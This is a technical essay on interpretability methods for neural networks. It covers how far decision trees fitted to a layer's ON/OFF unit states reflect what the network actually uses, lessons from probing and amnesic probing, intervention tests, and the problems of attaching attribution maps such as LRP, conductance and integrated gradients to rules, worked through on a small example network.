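A tree fitted to a layer's states shows that the class can be predicted from those states. It doesn't show that the later layers use the units in the tree, or that they use them in the same way. Suppose the small network from the first section had an extra unit $h_3$ with the same formula as $h_2$ but a weight of 0 to $g$. Then $h_3$ would be ON exactly when $h_2$ is ON, so a tree that tests $h_3$ would be as accurate as one that tests $h_2$, even though $h_3$ would have no effect on the output.

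Mouton and Davel write that their trees "closely mimic the neural network's behaviour from an external perspective", which is a claim only about predictions. They also make the stronger claim that the trees show how each layer makes its decisions. A tree fitted to examples needs separate evidence that the network uses the units that appear in it, whereas exact rules for ReLU networks don't, because they come from the weights.

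### Lessons from probing

A layer tree is a kind of probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from a network's hidden activations. Researchers have used probes on language models for about a decade and have argued about what the results show for nearly as long.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that represents each word in a sentence as a vector. They also trained probes on a control task, in which each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising them. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity.

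| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe is slightly more accurate than the others, but it is also very good at memorising, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. Its probe scored 74.48% on such a control task, although other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. Researchers still use control tasks, but adapt them to whatever a probe might exploit. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning to check that its probes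 detect more than position.

Even a highly selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use by removing the information from BERT, a language model, and checking whether it got worse at predicting words from their context. They trained a linear probe, deleted the direction in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe succeeded.

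A probe was 85% accurate at detecting whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the most common answer. But removing this information didn't reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.0% before and 94.2% after. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, calls such information "leftover".

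Deleting directions can also damage information unrelated to the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore compared each result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments, and the original method failed this comparison in two of them. The paper also tested mean projection, which deletes only one direction per label. The table shows BERT's accuracy at predicting words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

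| Information removed | Original method | Random directions, same number | Mean projection | Random directions, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Basic parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

The original method needed 779 deletions to remove grammatical relations from vectors of only 768 numbers, so the vectors can have kept very little information of any sort. With mean projection, BERT still seems to use all three kinds of information, but far less than the original method suggested.

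Another approach is activation patching, which replaces some of the activations in one run of the network with those from a run on another input. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied it to a vision transformer that counts objects. In the final layers, a probe on an image patch containing an object could predict the total count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that patch's activations didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but replacing the activations changed the answer.

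Within a single layer, the features that predict a property can also differ from the features the network uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2, an open language model. They ranked the model's sparse features twice, by their weight in the probe and by the slope of the model's answer with respect to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. In a test with 16 features per group, removing features that ranked highly on both lists switched 13% of the model's answers between true and false. Removing features that ranked highly only in the probe switched 6%, and removing random ones switched 1%. So a feature's weight in the probe was some, but not strong, evidence that the model used it.

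### Which findings apply to trees

A layer tree predicts the class, which is the network's own output, whereas a language model may not need parts of speech. In a plain feedforward network, everything that affects the output must pass through every layer, so a whole layer can't go unused the way the object patches did in the final layers of the vision transformer. A single unit can still go unused, as $h_3$ does.

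The control task doesn't apply directly either. Because words recur from sentence to sentence, a probe can memorise their labels, whereas test images are new. Memorisation is still a concern for very large trees, like the one for Mouton and Davel's first layer, but a tree with nine questions can memorise little. One could adapt the control by shuffling the labels among a layer's encodings and measuring how many more questions a tree then needs.

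The comparison with random directions is easier to adapt. If changing a unit from the tree affects the output no more than changing a random unit with similar activations, the unit from the tree isn't especially important.

### What ON and OFF leave out

The next layer receives the units' values, not their ON/OFF states, so a tree can predict the class well from ON/OFF conditions while the network relies on something those conditions omit. Shared encodings, like that of A and C, are the clearest case.

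How much units' values add to their states seems to depend on the question. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (2026) used eight units in a transformer layer to predict whether a token was in the top quarter for how much the layer's nonlinear part mattered. The units' states gave an accuracy of 79.2% and their values gave 78.8%. Neither did much better than always answering "no", which would be right for 75% of tokens. But the values contained additional information about how much the nonlinear part mattered.

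Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) ran a clearer test in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, replacing a layer's activations with ON/OFF states and then running the rest of the network. They trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied, and found that 34 units in its last MLP layer determined the answer. Each unit pushes the output towards "satisfiable", so the layer rule is IF at least 1 of the 34 units is high THEN satisfiable. The rule agreed with the network on more than 99.5% of formulas.

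Palumbo and colleagues then fitted decision trees that predict from the formula which units are high. When they set the units predicted to be high to 2 and the others to 0, the network's answer changed for only about 1.3% of formulas. But 2 is an amplified value, well above the 0.5 threshold for counting as high, and without the amplification about 25% of the answers changed. The later layers behave like the rule when a high unit is very high, but their output also depends on the values in between.

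The same experiment shows that rules can get units' states wrong without changing the network's output. The trees got at least one unit's state wrong for about 18% of formulas. A simpler set of rules did so for 31%, but using it with the amplified values changed only 0.3% of the answers. An error in one unit often doesn't affect the answer if another unit is high.

### Equally good trees with different units

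In deep layers, where many units are ON for nearly the same images, CART could often have chosen a different unit with the same result. Mouton and Davel used scikit-learn, which breaks exact ties between splits at random. A reader who sees a tree that uses units 66 and 20 can't tell whether another tree that uses units 31 and 74 would have done just as well.

Refitting the tree on resampled data would measure this. The network stays the same, and only the images used to fit the tree change:

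1. Draw 55,000 training images at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. List the encodings of these images and fit a new tree.
3. Repeat this 100 times.
4. For each pair of trees, compare the units they use and their predictions on test images.

If $U$ and $V$ are the sets of units in two trees, their overlap is

$$J(U,V) = \frac{|U \cap V|}{|U \cup V|}$$

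which is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Two trees that each use nine units and share three have an overlap of 3/15 = 0.2. If such trees agree on 97% of test images, the predictions are reliable but the choice of units is largely arbitrary. It also helps to report how often each unit appears. A unit that is in 95 of 100 trees deserves more attention than one that is in 20.

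Mouton and Davel didn't refit their trees this way. They trained three separate networks from different random starting points, so unit 66 in one doesn't correspond to unit 66 in another.

In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021) consider splits on single features poorly suited to data with many correlated features. Each split in their trees tests a weighted sum of several units, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. This can make trees smaller and more accurate, but the penalty may still keep one of two correlated units and drop the other, so these trees need the same check.

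### Forcing a unit into the other state

The most direct way to test a split is to switch the unit from ON to OFF, or from OFF to ON, and see whether the network responds as the tree predicts. The test uses an input whose path includes the split and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. The later layers compute a new output from the changed activations, and the tree makes a new prediction from the changed encoding.

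The small network shows what can happen. Its one-question tree assigns the positive class if $h_2$ is ON and the negative class otherwise.

| Input | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | $h_2$ forced to | New $g$ | Network's new class | Tree's new class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | negative | negative |
| B | 0 and 4 | 0 | 0 | negative | negative |
| C | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0 | 0 | negative | negative |
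| D | 2 and 3 | 0 | 1 | positive | negative |
| E | 0 and 0 | 0.3 | 0 | negative | positive |
| E | 0 and 0 | 4 | 3 | positive | positive |

The tree passes for A and B. For C, the tree and the network agree on the new class, but the network had already classified C as negative, so only the tree's class changed. Researchers should therefore compare the changes as well as the final classes. They should also report separately on cases where the tree predicts no change, because a tree can get many of those right even if its units have no effect. The two rows for E show that forcing a unit ON requires choosing a value, which the tree doesn't supply.

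A failed prediction doesn't prove that the network ignores the unit. Suppose $h_3$ is again a copy of $h_2$, but each now has a weight of 1/2. Forcing only $h_3$ to 0 for A lowers $g$ from 2 to 1 and the class remains positive, but forcing both to 0 makes the class negative. With correlated units, one should therefore test groups as well as single units.

This could be a difficult test for trees in deep layers. Unit 66 in the last layer of Mouton and Davel's network is ON only for 0s, so their tree classifies any image that turns it ON as a 0. If someone forced the unit ON for an image of a 3, the other 99 units would still have values typical of a 3, and the network would probably still return 3.

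### Activations the network never produces

Forcing a unit can create a combination of activations that no real input produces. If the inputs to the small network can't be negative, as with pixel brightness, then $h_2$ is OFF only when $x_1 + x_2 \leq 1$. In that case $h_1$ is at most 1 and $g$ is always OFF, so the rule "IF $h_2$ is OFF THEN negative" holds for every possible input. The test on D seems to refute the rule only because it combines $h_1 = 2$ with $h_2 = 0$, which can't happen.

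One remedy is to take the new value from a real input instead of choosing it by hand. This rules out values that the unit never has, but not impossible combinations. Taking $h_2 = 0$ from E and putting it into D gives the same result as before. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single values between enough pairs of inputs always produces unnatural combinations, unless the natural activations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes.

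It is safer to take the value from an input that has the tested unit in the other state but is otherwise similar in that layer. For A, the input (1, 0) is ideal because it has $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 0$. D has no such partner among non-negative inputs, so the test should leave it out. The number of inputs left out is also worth reporting, because the effects of two units that always change together may be impossible to separate with real data.

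An experiment with unnatural activations can seem to confirm a rule for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a small example with three ReLU units, one of which is OFF for every natural activation of either class. They shifted activations of one class by the average difference between the classes. The class changed in both test cases, but in one it changed only because that unit came ON. That result seems to confirm how the network tells the classes apart, but it depends on a unit that plays no part on real inputs.

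In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) looked for ways to detect this. They added hidden pathways to four language models, so they knew which interventions worked only because of those pathways. Measuring how far the changed activations were from the nearest natural ones didn't identify these cases. On one task, the measure did worse than chance for all four models.

A better check was to rerun the later layers with every unit limited to the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer. If the intervention's effect disappears, it depended on unnatural activity. The check worked well when individual later units left their usual range, but much less reliably when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their usual range. The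 check would be easy to add to a test of a layer tree. For small ReLU networks, it could start by searching for later units that are ON only after the intervention.

### The closest published tests

No published test seems to force individual conditions in an ON/OFF layer tree and compare the network's response with the tree's. Mouton and Davel didn't intervene on their networks. Palumbo and colleagues come close, but they replaced the whole layer's activations at once. This tests whether the full set of states is enough to give the right answer, not whether each condition matters. They also found their units by examining the network's weights rather than by fitting a tree to the layer.

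Hada and colleagues changed the units that appear in a tree's questions. They fitted a tree to the last convolutional layer of VGG16, which they had trained further to recognise 16 kinds of object. The tree used 1,366 of the layer's 8,192 units and misclassified 7.9% of test images, compared with 6.8% for the network.

A question in this tree sends an image to the right if a weighted sum of units is positive. ReLU outputs are never negative, so setting every unit with a negative weight to zero sends all images to the right. By combining such changes, Hada and colleagues could make the tree assign every image to the same class, or never assign a certain class. They then made the same changes in the network, usually to about 10 to 40 units, and report that the network behaved like the tree most of the time.

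This is good evidence that a tree fitted to a layer can find units that matter to the rest of the network. However, the trees' questions use weighted sums instead of ON/OFF states, and changing dozens of units at once doesn't test each unit's role. Setting so many units to zero may also create unnatural combinations of values, even though zero is normal for each unit.

### The case for description alone

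Layer trees can be useful even if the network does not use the units in them. They describe how a layer groups its inputs, which is a fact about the network, and can show at what depth the classes become easy to separate or which images a layer treats alike. Mouton and Davel found that a few odd 5s share an encoding with thousands of 3s. This is true whatever the later layers do with that encoding, and it could help a developer find unusual or mislabelled images.

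Huang and Chang's results support part of this defence. They point out that patching can show that some activations affect the answer, but not what information they contain. Intervening only on the middle layers of their network would show that the object patches mattered, but not that these patches contained little reliable information about the count. They therefore recommend using both methods.

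The defence works best for claims about the whole layer. A list of encodings would show which images the layer groups together without singling out any units, but a tree singles out nine, and readers will naturally take those to be the reason for the classification. If the claim is only descriptive, the tree shouldn't be used to predict the effect of removing unit 66. A heatmap for unit 66 would then explain a reliable sign of a 0, but not necessarily why the network returns 0.

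## What does an attribution score for a rule mean?

Even if a network does rely on unit 66, a heatmap for that unit doesn't explain the whole rule that contains it. An attribution method divides one number among the pixels, but a rule over hidden units has several numbers to choose from. The choice of number and the method of summarising scores across images can both change which pixels look important.

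### Three possible targets

One rule of the small network applies to B = (2, 3): IF $h_1$ is OFF AND $h_2$ is ON THEN positive. Attribution could connect this rule to the inputs by explaining the output of each unit, the distance of each unit from its threshold, or the truth of the whole rule. The table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ for each of these three targets. A distance is positive when the unit's condition in the rule holds. Occlusion replaces a feature with 0.

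| Target | Value at B | Gradient times input | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of $h_1$ | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and −2 |
| Output of $h_2$ | 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Distance for "$h_1$ is OFF", $x_2 - x_1$ | 1 | −2 and 3 | −2 and 3 |
| Distance for "$h_2$ is ON", $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | 4 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Truth of the rule | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

A unit's output shows how strongly the unit is ON, but the rule's condition depends only on whether that output passes the threshold. If the threshold is 0, a pixel that raises the output from 5 to 6 gets a high score even though the condition would hold without that pixel.

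The distance is closer to what the rule requires, and Odense used it for the face rule. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, subtracting a fixed threshold doesn't change the scores, but it gives the reader something to compare them with. Take the condition $h_2 > 1$ at A = (2, 1). The scores are 2 and 1, and the distance is also 1. Neither score is smaller than the distance, so setting either feature to 0 makes the condition fail. (This comparison is exact only while the unit's formula stays the same.)

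A rule's truth value is either 0 or 1, so its slope is zero except at the jump, where it is undefined. Gradient methods therefore return nothing useful, and integrated gradients will normally miss the jump because it falls between two sample points. Occlusion does work, and at B it gives $x_2$ all the credit because removing $x_2$ turns $h_1$ ON. But it gives $x_1$ a score of 0, even though $x_1$ pushes $h_1$ towards ON and a larger $x_1$ would break the rule.

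Occlusion works less well for M-of-N rules, because often more than M of their conditions are true. The rule "at least 1 of {$h_1$ is ON, $h_2$ is ON}" is true at B and stays true if either feature alone is set to 0, so both features score 0. Shapley values also take into account the effect of removing both, and give each feature 1/2. In Odense's face rule, all five conditions held and only three were needed, so covering one small part of the face might never make the rule false.

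One can also give the whole rule a distance. For a rule that requires at least M of N conditions, this is the M-th largest of the conditions' distances, which is positive exactly when the rule holds. If the distances in a 3-of-5 rule are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the rule's distance is 0.4. For a rule whose conditions are joined by AND, it is the smallest distance, which at B is 1 and belongs to $h_1$. The rule's distance changes gradually with the units' values, so gradient methods work, but at any one input they explain only the unit that sets the distance. The units' values also need a common scale. Nobody seems to have tried this on layer rules.

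Any target chosen for the rule differs from the network's output. At B, the rule holds because $x_2$ keeps $h_1$ OFF, but $h_1$ being OFF is not evidence for the positive class, since turning it ON would raise $g$. The condition is in the rule only because the tree tests $h_1$ first. The scores for $g$ at B are 2 and 3, so $x_1$ matters to the network even though it gets no credit for making the rule true.

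### Conditions that require a unit to be OFF

Gradient times input gives zeros for the output of $h_1$ at B because a ReLU's output is constant while it is OFF. This affects many conditions. For example, if each question in a nine-question tree splits off one digit that turns a unit ON, the rule for the last digit consists entirely of OFF conditions. A program that computed gradients of the units' outputs would draw nine blank maps for that rule.

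Using the value before the ReLU solves the problem for the unit itself, but not for OFF units below it. At E = (0.2, 0.3), both first-layer units are OFF, so the value of $g$ before its ReLU is −1 and has zero slope in every direction. Occlusion with a baseline of 0 doesn't help much. Removing $x_1$ changes nothing, and removing $x_2$ turns $h_1$ ON, which raises the value only to −0.8 and leaves $g$ OFF.

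To fix this, we can compare E with an input that turns $g$ ON. With A as the baseline, integrated gradients gives −3.08 for $x_1$ and 0.08 for $x_2$, which add up to the fall from 2 at A to −1 at E. So $g$ is ON at A but OFF at E because $x_1$ is much smaller at E. For images, a perturbation method must therefore be able to add ink as well as remove it.

### What drives a unit, and what passes through it

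A heatmap for unit 66 shows which pixels drive the unit, but not how much of a pixel's effect on the output passes through it. For example, the copy $h_3$ from the previous section has the same heatmap as $h_2$, but no pixel affects the output through $h_3$.

A feature can also matter in one layer and cancel out in the next. These are the scores at A by gradient times input:

| Target | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
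|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 2 | −1 |
| $h_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| $g$ | 4 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the maps for $h_1$ and $h_2$ wouldn't know that the two effects of $x_2$ cancel.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced the measure that answers the second question: $\phi_{i,k}$, the share of feature $i$'s integrated gradient that passes through unit $k$. They call it conductance. Adding up the shares of all the features gives the unit's total conductance:

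$$C_k = \sum_i \phi_{i,k} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The totals across a layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. For A, with the baseline (0, 0) and the value of $g$ before its ReLU as the target, the totals are 1 for $h_1$ and 2 for $h_2$. Their sum equals the target's increase of 3 from its baseline value.

Conductance can also be nonzero for a unit that is OFF, if the unit was ON somewhere between the baseline and the input. From A to B, $h_1$ falls from 1 to 0 and $h_2$ rises from 2 to 4. Their conductances for $g$ are −1 and 2. The −1 means that turning $h_1$ OFF worked against the positive class, which a reader can't tell from the rule for B.

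Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with simpler measures. A ReLU's activation is never negative, so it can't show whether the unit raises or lowers the output. Activation times gradient can give too large a score. For $\max(0, y - 1)$ at $y = 1.1$, it gives $y$ a score of 1.1, although the output is only 0.1. The conductance is 0.1 with a baseline of 0.

They then switched off single filters in an ImageNet classifier and measured the drop in the predicted class's score. On 100 images, conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the drop, and activation had 0.07. Activation times gradient had the highest correlation, 0.92, but they point out that removing filters one at a time favours it. Switching off an average of 3.7 high-conductance filters, out of more than 5,000, changed the predicted class.

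Computing conductance was slow until Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified the total to

$$C_k = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h_k}\,\frac{dh_k}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

The shortcut needs only the unit's value at each step from the baseline to the input. But it adds up the features before computing anything, so it ranks the units without mapping any unit's score back to the features. On an MNIST network, DeepLIFT was much faster than the shortcut and somewhat better at predicting the effect of switching off units.

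Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a compromise by restricting the sum to a patch of pixels $S$:

$$C_{k,S} = \sum_{i \in S} \phi_{i,k}$$

A similar shortcut makes this calculation fast for all units in a layer, so one can trace a bright spot in an ordinary heatmap to the units responsible for it. In a picture of two traffic lights, switching off the 1% of units in one layer that ranked highest for the right-hand light moved the attribution to the left-hand light, and the network remained confident of the class. For a layer tree, the same calculation could show whether the tree's units account for the parts of the image that matter to the network's prediction.

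LRP allows a similar restriction. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from the output as usual, but at a chosen layer they set the relevance of every unit outside a set $K$ to zero before continuing:

$$R_i = \sum_{k \in K} \frac{a_i\,w_{ik}}{\sum_m a_m\,w_{mk}}\,R_k$$

At A, with the biases included in the denominators, keeping only $h_1$ gives scores of 2 and −1, and keeping only $h_2$ gives 2 and 1. These match the units' own scores only because both units have a weight of 1 to $g$. If $h_1$'s weight were −1, the signs in its restricted map would flip, because $h_1$ would then count against the positive class. Restricted relevance can't explain an OFF condition, because an OFF unit has no relevance to pass on.

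Achtibat and colleagues used this to explain why a network classified a photograph as a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker. The ordinary map mostly marked the head. Maps for single channels separated a red spot and a black eye on the head from dots on the body, and the dots were the most relevant feature.

Achtibat and colleagues also recommend naming a unit from the images in which it has the most relevance for a given class, so the same unit can have different example images for different classes. Researchers usually pick the images that activate the unit most, but the network doesn't always use the unit in those images. *ERIC* and NeSyFOLD both name filters by activation, so the names describe what activates a filter, which may differ from what the filter contributes to the class in the rule.

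### Averages over a branch

A map for a whole branch of a tree has to summarise the scores of many inputs. Suppose that A and B are the only inputs in the branch "$g$ is ON", and that their scores for $g$ are (4, 0) and (2, 3). The average, (3, 1.5), is correct for the pair as a whole, because its two scores and the constant of −2 add up to 2.5, the mean value of $g$. But it describes neither input, since $x_2$ has no effect on $g$ near A and has the higher score at B.

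Averages can also hide a feature's effect completely. In the network that Monke and colleagues trained to compute $|x|$, the only feature, $x$, has an effect of −1 when it is negative and 1 when it is positive. These effects average to 0 if the inputs are spread evenly around zero. Averaging absolute values avoids this but loses the direction of the effect.

A better way is to average only within a linear region, where all inputs have the same coefficients. D = (3, 1) is in the same region as A and has scores of (6, 0), so their average is (5, 0), while B keeps its own map. But in Mouton and Davel's networks, nearly every training image has its own region. One could group the images by their encoding at the layer that the tree describes, since the networks' last layer has only 196 encodings. However, images with the same encoding may have activated different units in earlier layers, so their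 maps can differ.

A clustering program can also group the maps directly, without regions. Dividing each map by the sum of its absolute scores gives (1, 0) for A and D and (0.4, 0.6) for B, so the program would separate B from the other two. The reader would then get the average map and the number of images for each cluster. Someone still has to choose the number of clusters, and a different attribution method could produce different clusters.

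If a single map is necessary, it should come with a measure of spread. Over A, B and D, the average score of $x_2$ is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.4, which suggests that the average isn't typical. For images, a second heatmap could show the standard deviation at each pixel. Pixel averages also make sense only if the images are aligned. MNIST digits are centred, but in photographs of dogs the ears are in a different place each time.

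### Maps that barely depend on the later layers

Some variants of LRP draw nearly the same map whatever they are supposed to explain. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, traced the problem to variants that pass back only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{\max(0,\,a_i w_{ik})}{\sum_m \max(0,\,a_m w_{mk})}\,R_k$$

Each step backwards multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and repeated multiplication by such matrices makes the results from different starting points increasingly similar. Suppose that every layer has two units. The first passes 60% of its relevance to the first unit below and 40% to the second, and the second does the reverse. If all the relevance starts on the first unit, it becomes (0.6, 0.4), then (0.52, 0.48), then (0.504, 0.496). If it all starts on the second unit, it becomes (0.496, 0.504) after three layers,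 so the two relevance maps are nearly identical.

Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, this convergence always happens with enough layers. They also measured it in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network. For one photograph, VGG-16's maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Replacing the weights of the last layers with random numbers also left such maps nearly unchanged. Several methods that the proof doesn't cover had the same problem in practice, including a common LRP variant that gives some weight to negative contributions. DeepLIFT did not have it, and neither did the basic LRP formula, which behaves like gradient times input.

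This could be worse for a layer tree than for an ordinary heatmap, because the tree needs different maps for different units. Sixt and colleagues found that even random relevance values in the final layer produced nearly the same pattern at the input. A positive-only variant could therefore produce almost the same map for units 66 and 20. Mouton and Davel suggest LRP as a replacement for their average images but don't specify a variant.

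Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, defended the criticised methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They objected to ranking methods by how much a map changes when the network's last layers are randomised. Pure noise would get an excellent score on this test, and gradients in deep networks are noisy.

They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure, because the earlier layers still work and their strongest activations tend to dominate the later layers. By their formula, if the activations in one region are at least ten times as large as those in another of the same size, the weaker region has only about a 3% chance of contributing more to a unit with random weights. When they covered the highest-scoring parts of images with blurred patches, several LRP variants were much better than gradient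 times input or integrated gradients at identifying the parts that mattered to the prediction.

This is a good argument against using the randomisation test to rank methods. It doesn't explain the cat and the spaniel, since nobody had randomised that network, and the main argument doesn't address the convergence proof. The occlusion results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because ImageNet photographs usually show one main object. A map that finds that object will do well even if it would be the same for any other class.

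Arras and colleagues offered another defence, based on a set of images with questions about the objects in them. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, repeated the experiment with a positive-only variant and found that the maps didn't visibly change for a wrong answer or a different question. The theory behind these variants approximates each layer around a reference point that must lie in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf found that, in a small untrained network, at most 38.7% of the reference points for one common variant met this requirement.

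Newer results depend on the variant and the network. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the randomisation test with every layer randomised. On VGG-16, the ε-rule's maps kept their original pixel ranking best, with a similarity of 0.341, while plain gradients were close to 0. On ResNet-50, the LRP variants scored about 0.25, much like integrated gradients. These similarities are far lower than those of the near-identical maps that Sixt and colleagues found, but that earlier work tested different variants and randomised only the last few layers.

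In transformers, the softmax in the attention layers causes a separate problem. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compared LRP scores with the effect of removing one word at a time from film reviews. The correlation was 0.22 for an LRP variant that passes relevance through the softmax and 0.52 for one that doesn't. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports that LRP was more faithful than the other methods tried on transformers for gene activity. But the researchers used the same test to choose the LRP variant for each model, which gave LRP an advantage.

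Anyone who attaches LRP maps to a layer tree can easily check for the problem by drawing maps for several units of the same layer on the same image. If units with very different weights get the same map, the map reflects the image and the early layers and can't explain why the rule contains one unit and not another.

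## How can combined explanations be compared and validated?

Drawing attribution maps for several units shows whether the map depends on the unit, but not whether it is accurate. A different attribution method may give a different map for the same unit, and a combined explanation can mislead even when its rules and its map are each accurate.

### Disagreement on a single input

For the input B = (2, 3), with the output $g$ as the target and (0, 0) as the baseline, the methods don't agree on which feature matters most:

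| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 3 | $x_2$ |
| Integrated gradients | 1.2 | 1.8 | $x_2$ |
| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | $x_1$ |
| Shapley values | 2 | 1 | $x_1$ |

The unit $h_1$ is OFF at B and along the straight line from the baseline to B. The first two methods therefore reflect only $h_2$, which weights both features equally, so they rank $x_2$ first because its value is larger. Occlusion and Shapley values also use the output at (2, 0), where $h_1$ is ON and offsets part of the drop. Removing $x_2$ lowers $g$ only from 3 to 2, while removing $x_1$ lowers it to 1.

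All four methods agree when the baseline is (1, 2). This point and every mixture of it with B are in the same linear region as B, where $g$ is $x_1 + x_2 - 2$. Each method therefore gives each feature a score of 1, provided that gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the distance from the baseline instead of by the input.

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models of any kind. It traces disagreement to interactions and dependence between features, and splits the input space into regions where these have little influence. One example contains the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is either −1 or 1. Over the whole space, the effect of $x_1$ on its own averages to zero, but its effect together with $x_2$ does not. Once the inputs are split by $x_2$, both ways of measuring give $3x_1$ where $x_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ where $x_2 = -1$. A decision tree can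 define such regions, so rules can help attribution as well as benefit from it.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six attribution methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. They first interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most of the interviewees cared about which features came first, in what order and with what sign, and not about the exact scores. The simplest of the resulting measures is the share of top features that two explanations have in common:

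$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)\,|}{k}$$

This measure can be high simply because a dataset has few features. One of the datasets, COMPAS, describes criminal defendants by seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random choices would average 0.71. Stricter measures showed more disagreement. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several inputs. For the news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

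The results for photographs depended on what counted as a feature. LIME and a version of SHAP, which both scored large segments of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the slope over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001. But SmoothGrad doesn't multiply the slope by the input. On COMPAS too, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with integrated gradients, while pairs that mixed the two groups disagreed. Much of this disagreement is therefore between two different quantities. (The main text of the study doesn't give the overall median correlation of below 0.5 that Sarpong and Commey attribute to it.)

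Newer studies also find mixed agreement between explanations. *CID* (2025) found that SHAP, LIME and a third method, DiCE, mostly chose the same top features on medical data, while the method it introduced chose others. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) kept the attribution method the same and compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same input, across 20 datasets. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of cases, and all three differed in 8.0%. An explanation of one accurate model is therefore weak evidence about another, including a student network trained to imitate it.

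### What agreement is worth

*XALIGN* (2026), a tool for comparing explanations visually, treats agreement between methods as a sign that an explanation is not an artefact of one technique, and disagreement as a reason to investigate. Sarpong and Commey are more cautious, arguing that disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods use the same baseline and define feature removal in the same way. They recommend that, before reporting a disagreement, researchers check that both methods explain the same output with the same features, compare the methods' baselines, and measure how much of the disagreement comes from sampling error.

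Their argument also implies that agreement between methods is limited evidence. At B, gradient times input and integrated gradients agree because neither accounts for $h_1$, so a third method that also ignored $h_1$ would add no evidence. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the amount of disagreement between explanations can be controlled. This could give users more consistent explanations, but their agreement would no longer be independent evidence that any of them is right.

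### Comparison with exact scores

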